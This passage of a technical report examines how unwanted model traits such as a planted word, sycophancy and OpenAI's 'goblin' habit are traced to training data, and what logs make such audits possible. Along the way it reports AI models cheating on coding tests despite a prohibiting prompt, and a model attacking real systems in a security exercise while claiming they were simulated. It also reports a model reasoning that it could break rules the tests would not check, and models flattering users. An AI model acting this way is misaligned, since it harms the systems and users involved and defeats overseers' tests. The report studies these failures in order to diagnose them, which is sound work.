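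After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. Across three runs, similarity in gradient direction ranked the responses correctly 49%, 62% and 63% of the time, and gradient size 73%, 52% and 74% of the time. When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the second run's checkpoint, the result for direction fell from 62% to 53%, which could be chance. The planted behaviour also varied, appearing on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts despite identical settings.

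Nautiyal found one signal that held across all three seeds by comparing the gradient for the tokens of QZXBT alone with a target taken from the word's occurrences in real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target instead had the word artificially placed at the start of a reply, the similarities were negative or close to zero. In a long response, the other tokens may outweigh the few that carry the behaviour. Scoring short passages could therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, but this test required knowing in advance which word mattered.

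The study has a single author and tests one small model on a behaviour that began with supervised examples. The problem with gradient size depends on how GRPO normalises rewards, so it may not apply to DPO. Even so, the methods failed to find the responsible rollouts reliably, although QZXBT is far more conspicuous than most unwanted traits.

### When the cause is spread across the dataset

An attribution method can only find a small set of responsible data if one exists, so Nautiyal planted one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a behaviour that seems to have no such set. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 different replies, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32%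 after.

The preference data, Dolci, contain no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involve a conversation with several turns. A text search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and the model doesn't abandon a correct answer under pressure in any of them. A judge model found that the chosen responses agree with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

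The researchers tried to find the cause with a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's method, but removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce the behaviour. The variant's only change is that it takes the activations for the new responses from the model after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri use the earlier model for both responses and found that this works better, so the change could partly explain the failure.

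Other evidence for a diffuse cause does not depend on that method. The researchers trained models on random subsets of one part of Dolci that makes up about half of the dataset. Training on about 75,000 of these pairs produced as much sycophancy as training on all of Dolci. Leave-one-out retraining would therefore show almost no effect from any single pair. The researchers also used another scoring method to select the 25,000 pairs from the same part that should have taught sycophancy most strongly. Depending on the settings, training on these pairs produced either no more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000 or less than three percentage points more.

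Blank and colleagues found the cause by looking at which models had written the responses. In the half of Dolci used for these tests, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below its level before DPO. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the difference came from which responses were marked as preferred.

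DPO can pick up such a contrast because it compares the two responses. If model $C$ writes all the chosen responses and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. This rewards a student for writing whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. The researchers approximated the effect on sycophancy by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two models' rates of sycophancy. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of writers, this quantity predicted the student's sycophancy with an $R^2$ of 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected responses accounts for much of the effect.

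Bhalla and colleagues trained on the same data but found little overall change in sycophancy. The choice of test may explain the difference. Bhalla and colleagues used general sycophancy benchmarks, on which their model already scored high before DPO, while Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer. An investigator could reach opposite conclusions about a dataset depending on which of these tests they used. The base model probably doesn't explain the difference, because Blank and colleagues saw sycophancy more than double when they used Dolci to train another model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the same base as Bhalla and colleagues' main model.

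The experiments cover models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and a fixed preference dataset. In most self-rewarding loops, the same policy writes both responses in a pair, so the pairs don't contrast two writers. But some loops pair a new model's responses with an older one's, which could similarly spread a difference between the two models across the whole dataset. In those loops, an investigator should test the effect of replacing one of the models before searching for individual bad examples.

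### What a convincing attribution must show

A ranking should first do better than controls that contain no information about the behaviour. For GRPO, these include gradient size and fluency, since either can make a targeted method look successful. For stored pairs, the investigator can remove an equal number at random. Having a judge model read the text, as Xiao and Aranguri did, is also worthwhile, because an elaborate method is less useful if reading works equally well.

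The calculation must also be able to detect the cause. In an early version of BehaviorTrace, a bug limited the recorded gradients to the first 65,536 parameters, which didn't include the parameters for the planted word. Nautiyal notes that scores from this version could neither support nor refute an attribution method. The final version compresses the whole gradient instead.

To show that a result is stable, an investigator needs several training runs with different random seeds, not just repeated test prompts. Methods that score sampled responses also need several samples from each checkpoint. With only one sample, the investigator could publish the 62% from Nautiyal's second run without learning that new responses from the same checkpoint would give 53%.

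The most direct evidence comes from retraining the model without the suspected data and comparing it with a model retrained without a random set of the same size. If the model generates its training data over several rounds, the investigator must also state whether later rounds used the logged responses or new ones from the retrained model. If the behaviour remains, its cause may be spread across much of the data, and the next test is to change a whole source, such as the judge or the model that wrote the responses.

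Meeting this standard takes a lot of compute. Using three seeds each for the full data, the targeted removal and the random removal requires nine training runs. Measuring the interventional effect in a self-training loop also requires each altered run to generate and judge its own data in every later round.

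## How OpenAI traced the goblin habit in its GPT-5 models

When OpenAI's models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, the company looked for the cause in usage statistics, training logs and text searches. Few developers would repeatedly retrain a production model to explain a verbal habit. OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) gives fairly convincing evidence that one reward was a source of the habit, but weaker evidence of how the habit spread from there.

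### From a complaint to a count

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the investigators to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

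This before-and-after comparison makes it unlikely that employees had simply read too much into a few odd answers. It doesn't rule out a change in what users were asking about, since any model will mention goblins to people who discuss fantasy games. OpenAI also gives only relative increases, so the word could still have been rare after the rise. The company did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

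GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in goblin mentions, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose between personalities, each with its own system prompt. The Nerdy prompt instructed the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to use playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

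OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly, and the concentration of goblin mentions in the nerdy personality is good evidence against that explanation. But this is still a correlation in ordinary traffic. The personality's prompt asks for a playful style, which might lead the model to mention creatures even if nothing went wrong in training, and people who choose a nerdy personality may bring up goblins more often themselves.

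OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell, and PC Gamer says they plummeted. But the drop is weak evidence about training. If Nerdy responses supplied two thirds of the mentions, replacing them with ordinary responses would cut the total by about 66% even if the model hadn't changed.

### What the 76.2% measures

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs the model had generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

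The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not the probability that a response with a goblin beats one without. A dataset counts as positive however small the advantage, so creature outputs could have won 51% of comparisons in those datasets or 90%. OpenAI reports neither the size of the advantage nor the number of datasets.

Whether chance could explain the result depends on the number of datasets. The 76.2% figure could mean 16 datasets out of 21, for example. A reward indifferent to creatures would favour them in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets about 1.3% of the time, and if Codex had checked 50 such rewards, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one doing so. If the figure means 160 out of 210, chance is not a plausible explanation. In either case, coincidence is less plausible because the reward that stood out belongs to the personality the production data had already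 pointed to.

Comparing outputs within the same task rules out the possibility that outputs with creatures score higher only because they come from tasks on which models score well. But it doesn't show whether the reward favours the creature words themselves or the writing around them. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test which explanation is right without training a model, by replacing the creatures in stored outputs with plainer words and scoring the outputs again, but it doesn't report doing so.

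Whether the reward favoured goblins specifically or a playful style in general makes little difference to how the habit grows. Training makes the whole output more probable, including the goblin, and even a slight preference can compound over rounds. The difference matters more for fixing the habit, because if the reward favoured the style, the model could still pick up another playful tic after the examples with goblins were deleted.

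### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it did not obviously explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if one rate tripled from 1% to 3%, the other might triple from 0.01% to 0.03%.

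Proportional growth is what one would expect if training raised the log-odds of the word by the same amount $\delta$ under every prompt. For a rare word with probability $p$, the new probability is then roughly

$$p' \approx e^{\delta}\,p$$

whatever the starting rate. The result counts against the idea that the prompt alone produced the creatures, because samples without the prompt changed too. But the rates would also rise together if some other reward favoured creatures everywhere. Kim and Choi trained their students in pairs to rule out a shared cause of this kind. A second run from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward would separate the two explanations. OpenAI reports no retraining of this kind, and concludes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

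Outside researchers have since tested how easily a goblin habit spreads between prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, then counted goblin mentions under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

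The model's history made a large difference to how often it mentioned goblins. The table gives the percentage of answers that did so after training with persona prompts, without any system prompt, or in both ways.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt used in training | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

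Training a fresh model with a persona prompt barely changed how often it showed the habit under other prompts. When a model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same training was followed by a higher rate of the habit under all prompts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model under all prompts. Across the four behaviours, what the model learned tended to spread less to other prompts when the training prompt moved its activations further from their default state. The average correlations were 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

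These results fit OpenAI's suspicion that reused outputs helped the goblin habit spread. If answers written under the Nerdy prompt later served as ordinary training examples, they would teach the habit in the default setting, from which it spreads easily. But the goblin experiments used supervised imitation, whereas OpenAI's account begins with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can spread a behaviour even when outputs aren't reused. In a reinforcement-learning experiment by the same researchers, a model trained under a programmer's prompt learned to cheat on coding tests. It cheated in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it.

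### The outputs that trained GPT-5.5

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some rewarded outputs mention a creature, and the model then mentions creatures more often in its rollouts. Some rollouts become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention creatures.

To check the last part, OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the habit from these examples, and not from reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI proposes the reuse of model outputs as a mechanism, but the search doesn't show how many of the examples an earlier model had written, and OpenAI doesn't measure how much their reuse contributed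 to the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality after launching GPT-5.4, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because it began training before OpenAI found the cause. Creature mentions increased again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality.

The increase in GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, because the model's users could not select that prompt. The increase could have come from the Nerdy reward, the supervised examples, or both. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was active while GPT-5.5 trained, and a developer can train a model on a reward for a personality that the released product lacks.

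The repair can't settle this either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time. Separating their effects would take at least four training runs, one for each combination of reward (kept or removed) and data (original or filtered), with each run generating its own later rollouts.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it. The instruction bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. While it is in place, the number of goblin mentions in Codex reflects the instruction as well as the model. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so an investigator could count mentions with and without it.

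The whole account comes from OpenAI, which trained the models, and the post mentions no outside review. Redwood Research reviewed a different OpenAI investigation in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which examines whether some models became harder to monitor after OpenAI accidentally rewarded or penalised their written reasoning. The reviewer found that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the accident would otherwise have caused. A reviewer of the goblin case could similarly have asked for the number of datasets and the missing training runs.

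### When several changes act together

OpenAI had more trouble tracing the cause of a problem a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

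OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes a more complicated case, in which an update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no test that removed the changes one at a time.

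Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but they could still have been harmful together. Suppose a flattering answer originally scores 0.15 below a plain one, and each of two changes raises its score by 0.1. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.05 below the plain one, but with both it scores 0.05 above. Removing either change would make the plain answer score higher again, so a leave-one-out test would attribute the whole problem to each of them.

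Going back to the earlier model was a cleaner intervention than anything in the goblin investigation. It restored more balanced behaviour, so something in the update had caused the problem, but the rollback could not identify which part. In the goblin case, OpenAI suspected a much more specific cause but never reported removing it on its own.

The company also had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time. The model generally did well on the company's other tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no specific word like "goblin" to add to a list.

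### A later search for a cause

Developers rarely publish attempts to trace a trait back through model-written training data. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to trace biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The report did not attribute the trait to any single cause. Biased reasoning had been especially severe in Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems during a security exercise while insisting that they were simulated.

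The investigators used other language models to search the reinforcement learning logs for milder cases. These classifiers flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in the run and 2.0% late. The most common form, found in 42.1% of flagged episodes, was the model reasoning that it could break a rule because the tests would not check for it. A narrower search found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts as part of a simulation in about 0.025% of episodes.

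Anthropic concludes that training did not obviously reward biased reasoning, because the rates did not rise. Comparing rewards within the same task would give stronger evidence. A reward could favour biased reasoning in some tasks while the rest of training reduced it, leaving the overall rate flat or falling.

The company did run a kind of experiment that the goblin post lacks. It compared two models trained from the same checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, the final Mythos 5 and a version trained on more alignment environments. These environments include impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the final model and 2.8 in the alternative version, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

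The two models share a starting point, so nothing before the fork can explain the difference between them. But only one model was trained from each branch, so some of the difference may be due to chance variation between runs. The result also identifies training that reduces biased reasoning, but not what produced that reasoning. Anthropic still does not fully understand the root cause, or why the problem was so severe in this model.

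### What made the goblins traceable

OpenAI could measure the goblin habit with a text search, so it could easily compare millions of responses and apply the same definition to users' conversations, rollouts and supervised examples. Mentions of frogs needed a closer look, but most traits require examining every case. Agreement with a user may be sincere rather than sycophantic, and identifying biased reasoning requires judging the evidence. When a trait is rare, errors in these judgements can outnumber the true cases. If a classifier wrongly flagged one episode in a thousand, it would produce four false alarms for every true case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.025% of episodes.

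The habit was also concentrated in a small part of the product that had its own prompt and reward. If the same number of goblin mentions had been spread evenly across all ChatGPT responses, the investigators would have had no particular reason to suspect the Nerdy reward. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied was not concentrated in this way.

Finally, OpenAI still had rollouts from training and could match them by task and reward signal. Without these rollouts, it would have known that users of the Nerdy personality saw more goblins, but not that a reward favoured goblins. Stored rollouts help less when a trait leaves no readable sign, as in Kim and Choi's experiments.

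Even with these advantages, OpenAI found the source of the goblin habit, which it first measured in November 2025, only after it had launched GPT-5.4 and begun training GPT-5.5.

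## Records and training choices that keep a loop open to audit

Deleting the rollouts after each update saves little disk space, because copies of the model take up far more, and it permanently rules out the kind of comparison that led OpenAI to the goblin reward. Even if a developer keeps both the rollouts and the model copies, a second run may not reproduce the first.

### What each round should store

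| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Each prompt exactly as the model received it | Did the model see what the developers think it saw? |
| All candidate responses, including discarded ones | How common was the habit before the judge chose? |
| The judge's scores, labels and written reasons | Which responses did the judge favour? |
| The judge's weights and instructions | How would the judge score an edited response? |
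| The constitution's version and the principle drawn | Which wording applied to this comparison? |
| The policy before and after the round | Did the trait appear during this round? |
| The reference model | How much weight did a preference pair get? |
| Batch order and optimiser state | How did one update change the parameters? |
| Token ids and their sampling probabilities | How likely was this response under the model that wrote it? |
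| Seeds, settings, software versions and hardware | Can the developer produce the same run again? |
| Filters and choices between checkpoints | What else determined which data and which model continued? |

Discarded candidates are easy to overlook because the model never trains on them. Suppose a metaphor appears in 30% of all candidates and 45% of the chosen ones. The judge's choices are making it more common. If the developer stored only the chosen responses, an auditor would see the 45% but could not tell whether the judge preferred the metaphor or the policy wrote it that often.

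The log also needs the text of each response. BehaviorTrace's logs stored hashes instead, which can confirm that two responses are identical but can't show what either contained.

The optimiser state matters because optimisers such as Adam use running averages of past gradients as well as the latest gradient. With a common setting, a gradient still has about 35% of its original weight in the running average ten steps later. Resuming training from the parameters alone will therefore produce a different next update.

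### Reading, replaying and rerunning

Reading a run means searching its logs and comparing their contents, as OpenAI did with Codex. This requires only the text, the scores and enough labels to match outputs by task. It can show that a reward favoured goblins, but not what the model would have been like without that reward.

Replaying a run means training again on the logged responses, usually with something removed, to measure the replay effect. This requires the starting checkpoint, the order of the batches and the exact update rule. Before removing anything, the developer should replay the complete log. If the result differs from the original model by more than chance would explain, the log is missing something.

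To rerun a loop from a branch point, the developer loads a saved checkpoint, changes one component, such as the judge's instructions, and lets the altered model generate its own data from then on. The developer also runs an unaltered branch for comparison. The average difference between the two branches, over enough runs, gives the interventional effect. The developer doesn't need to reproduce the original responses word for word, but does need a judge that still works. If another company supplied the judge over the internet, the developer has no weights to save, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. In some loops, the developer can use logged probabilities instead of generating new data, but the calculation becomes impractical over long sequences.

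### The cost of storage

A loop with 5,000 prompts per round, four candidates per prompt, 500 tokens per candidate and ten rounds generates 100 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, the text takes up 400 MB, which would fit on an old memory stick. If each prompt yields one preference pair and a batch holds 50 pairs, the run takes 1,000 training steps.

One checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. For each parameter, a common training set-up also keeps a 32-bit copy and two 32-bit running averages, which together add 96 GB.

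| What the developer keeps | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Text of all candidates | 0.4 GB |
| Token ids and the probability of each sampled token | 0.8 GB |
| Ids and probabilities of the 128 likeliest tokens at each position | 100 GB |
| Parameters after each of 10 rounds | 160 GB |
| Parameters and optimiser state after each round | 1.1 TB |
| Parameters after each of 1,000 steps | 16 TB |
| Parameters and optimiser state after each step | 112 TB |

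There is little reason to discard the text, but saving the model's parameters at every step takes a lot of storage. The problem is worse in online DPO, because the policy that writes the responses changes at every step. Saving every step of a 12,000-step run, like the summarisation experiment of Guo and colleagues, would take 192 TB for a model with 16 GB of parameters.

A sensible compromise is to save the full state once per round and recompute the steps in between from the logged data when needed. In the example, an investigator would repeat at most 99 steps to reach any point in the run. This works only if repeating the steps gives the same result, which it often doesn't on ordinary training systems.

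### Why a saved seed may not reproduce a run

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses, but not the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after every addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the rounded result.

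Errors of this size matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the model chose between "know" and "have". "Know" was more likely under one hardware set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), and "have" was more likely under another (46.65% to 46.64%). The two responses diverged after that word.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran the same models in 12 configurations, varying the type and number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause any variation. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using BF16, the standard deviation across configurations was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition problems and about 9,200 tokens for response length. For an ordinary model of the same size, it was 1.71 points and 211 tokens. When the researchers used 32-bit arithmetic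 throughout, the variation on these problems disappeared in both models.

On a shared server, the number of requests processed together (the batch size) depends on how many requests other users are sending. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which considers this varying load the main reason that nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers. According to a forum summary of the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same prompt produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs, but only one when the software always added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

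Training loops sample their responses, so the random draws must repeat too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to attach a seed to each request. The software adds seeded noise $G_v$ to the model's raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ and picks

$$y=\arg\max_v\,(z_v+G_v)$$

A sampler can add seeded random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, the sampler chooses each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The same input and seed always give the same token, regardless of which other requests share the batch. An investigator could also give an original and a slightly altered model the same noise, which would remove some of the chance variation between branches. The two models would mostly choose the same tokens until the alteration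 changed which of two closely scored tokens ranked first.

With this and several other changes, LMSYS and its collaborators obtained identical training curves from two GRPO runs of Qwen3-8B. They had to use an older version of one attention program and set deterministic options in three other pieces of software. Generation became 34.35% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At the time, it worked only for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every token, and a single copy of the model could run across at most two GPUs.

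Hardware differences also make auditing harder, since an auditor may not have the GPUs that the developer used. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested the 32-bit method of Yuan and colleagues on three types of GPU. None of the seven test calculations gave bit-identical results on all three. The differences were tiny, so the chosen tokens would usually still match, but this was not guaranteed. Their own version fixes the order of every addition. It made the results of all seven calculations identical across the GPUs and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the older method. It covers a model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic. Other parts can still vary between GPUs, and the work concerns text generation, not training.

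They also came across a much simpler cause. The standard prompt template for one of their models inserts the current date, so when their tests ran past midnight, the same request became a different prompt, and apparent disagreement between GPUs rose by up to 37.60%. A log containing the template and the user's message would look complete but omit the date, so a developer should save the prompt after the software has filled in the template.

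### When two programs disagree about one model

Reinforcement-learning systems usually run one program to sample responses quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but their calculations differ slightly, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that most differences were small, but for some tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

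The paper tests whether this mismatch matters by using a sampling program whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. In runs of a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 under an ordinary sampler, but reached 0.753 under the matched one. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so an auditor who searched for bad examples in the run with the ordinary sampler would have missed the cause.

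The mismatch also undermines gradient-based attribution, which assumes that each token's probability moves in the direction its advantage indicates. Over the first ten steps of a smaller run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, but all moved in the right direction with the matched sampler.

There is a further gap when the sampler runs on old weights while the trainer moves ahead, which some systems allow for speed. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two problems exactly. Let $q$ be the probability with which the sampler drew a token $y$. Let $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ be the trainer's probabilities for it under the trainer's current weights and under the sampler's weights. Then

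$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{q(y)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{q(y)}$$

The term with $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ comes from the stale weights and grows as training proceeds, while the term with $q$ comes from the software and stays roughly constant. An auditor can calculate both only if the log includes $q$ and the version of the policy that generated each response. Recalculating the probability later with the training software gives $p$, not $q$. The log also needs token ids, because retokenizing the stored text can produce a different sequence.

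Mixture-of-experts models need one more record because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the sampler and trainer may choose different ones. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy that records the sampler's choices and repeats them during training.

Li and colleagues also trained several models with the same recipe and measured how far apart they ended up, a distance they call the noise floor. When the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, an uncorrected 0.6-billion-parameter model ended up 345 times as far from properly trained models as those models were from each other. Their correction reduced this to 1.93 times. An investigator who removes a suspected cause could compare the resulting change with the noise floor, since a change no larger than that is not evidence of an effect.

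This distance measure has limits, though. The corrected model solved 31.7% of the test puzzles and the properly trained one solved 46.5%, even though the measured distance between them was almost within the noise. The researchers measured distance on text from the initial model, which may miss changes that appear in text only the trained models write.

### Restarting the policy and replacing the judge

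Developers can reduce the history an auditor has to trace by restarting each round from the same initial model, so that old updates don't carry over in the weights. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, traits that grew reliably under continual DPO mostly stopped growing with restarts.

A fixed judge is also attractive because the developer stores it only once, and identical responses to a prompt get comparable scores in round 1 and round 10. But training against it risks over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues attributed their models' boilerplate to this kind of over-training. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), response quality as people judge it usually improves at first and then often falls as training continues.

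The alternative is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the humans. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and in each of four rounds they trained a much smaller judge on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. The policy then maximised

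$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r_\phi$ is the small judge's score and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy's starting point. With $\beta=0.0001$ the penalty was weak. Even a policy whose responses had become $e^{200}$ times as probable as under the starting model, on a logarithmic average, lost only 0.02 points of reward.

At about that distance, the quality of first-round policies collapsed. Fourth-round policies still scored positively there, so retraining the judge helped. Some over-optimisation remained, however, and the gains flattened after three rounds.

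Restarting the policy each round and training the judge on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting also limits how far the policy can improve. Their models were very small, so continuing from the previous round might be safer with a stronger judge.

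Pooling all comparisons gives an auditor one growing file that is easy to search, but a wrong label from the first round then directly affects every later judge. Training the judge also takes more compute as the pool grows. Over ten equal rounds, the developer processes 55 rounds' worth of comparisons, compared with 10 when each judge trains only on the newest.

A reasonable compromise is to freeze the judge within each round, replace it only between rounds, and keep every version. Over-optimisation then has less time to develop, and investigators know exactly when the standard changed.

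### Anchoring the reference model and the data

Freezing the reference model stops old mistakes from building up through it, but researchers disagree about whether that is worth the cost. Zhang and colleagues argue that updating the reference avoids bottlenecks and reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. They replace it with the current policy whenever, for any preference pair,

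$$|g(y_w)-g(y_l)|\ \ge\ \beta^{\,c-1}$$

where $g$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference from the DPO loss and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

This also helps with attribution. With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, the limit is about 3.2, and the weight $w$ of a pair in the DPO gradient always lies between 0.42 and 0.58, whereas without a limit it can approach 0 or 1. Pairs therefore count nearly the same whenever they arrive, so an investigator can estimate their effect without the reference model. However, the log must record every replacement, and a trait can still accumulate across replacements.

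Fu and Xue propose a merged reference that combines all the policies so far, so the developer at least has to keep them. When Fu and Xue left the merging weights unconstrained, the weights tended to settle on a single policy, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

Another way to limit the loop's drift is to mix fixed human-written data into every round. The earlier small model of a verbal habit gives a rough idea of how much is needed. Suppose the judge prefers the habit 60% of the time, people use it in 1% of their answers, and a share $m$ of each round's training data comes from people. While the habit is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by about $1.2\,(1-m)$, so its growth compounds only if $m$ is below one sixth. The habit levels off at about 4% of answers with 20% human data, but eventually reaches 46% with 10%. A stronger preference in the judge would require more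 human data.

A fixed dataset can be a poor anchor, however. Wang and colleagues, whose temporal method pairs responses from different generations of a model, also tested SPIN, which takes every chosen response from an existing dataset and every rejected one from the current policy. After two rounds of SPIN, the model's length-adjusted win rate was 7.09%, down from the starting model's 8.73%. This is only indirect evidence about mixing in a small share of human data, because the dataset was partly model-written and supplied every chosen response.

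### Checking a judge against its predecessor

In self-rewarding training, the developer can't freeze the judge without freezing a copy of the policy. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the previous round's model as a check. The current policy writes five responses to a prompt. The current and previous models then each rank the responses by how much more probable each one is under that model than under the initial model. If the two rankings agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs, the prompt's consistency is 0.8.

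The method averages consistency over all prompts to get a single number $C$ and trains on

$$C\,\ell(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\ell(y_l,y_w)$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss with the chosen response first. When $C$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When $C$ is 0.5, the loss gives the two orders equal weight, so the policy learns no preference between the responses.

In ordinary self-rewarding training of a Llama-3 model, consistency was 0.39 and then 0.46. Random rankings would average 0.5, so rankings from successive judges disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. With CREAM, consistency was 0.73 and then 0.92. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics tests, before preference training and after each of two rounds.

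| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2, 81.0, 80.7 | 49.4, 48.0, 40.1 |
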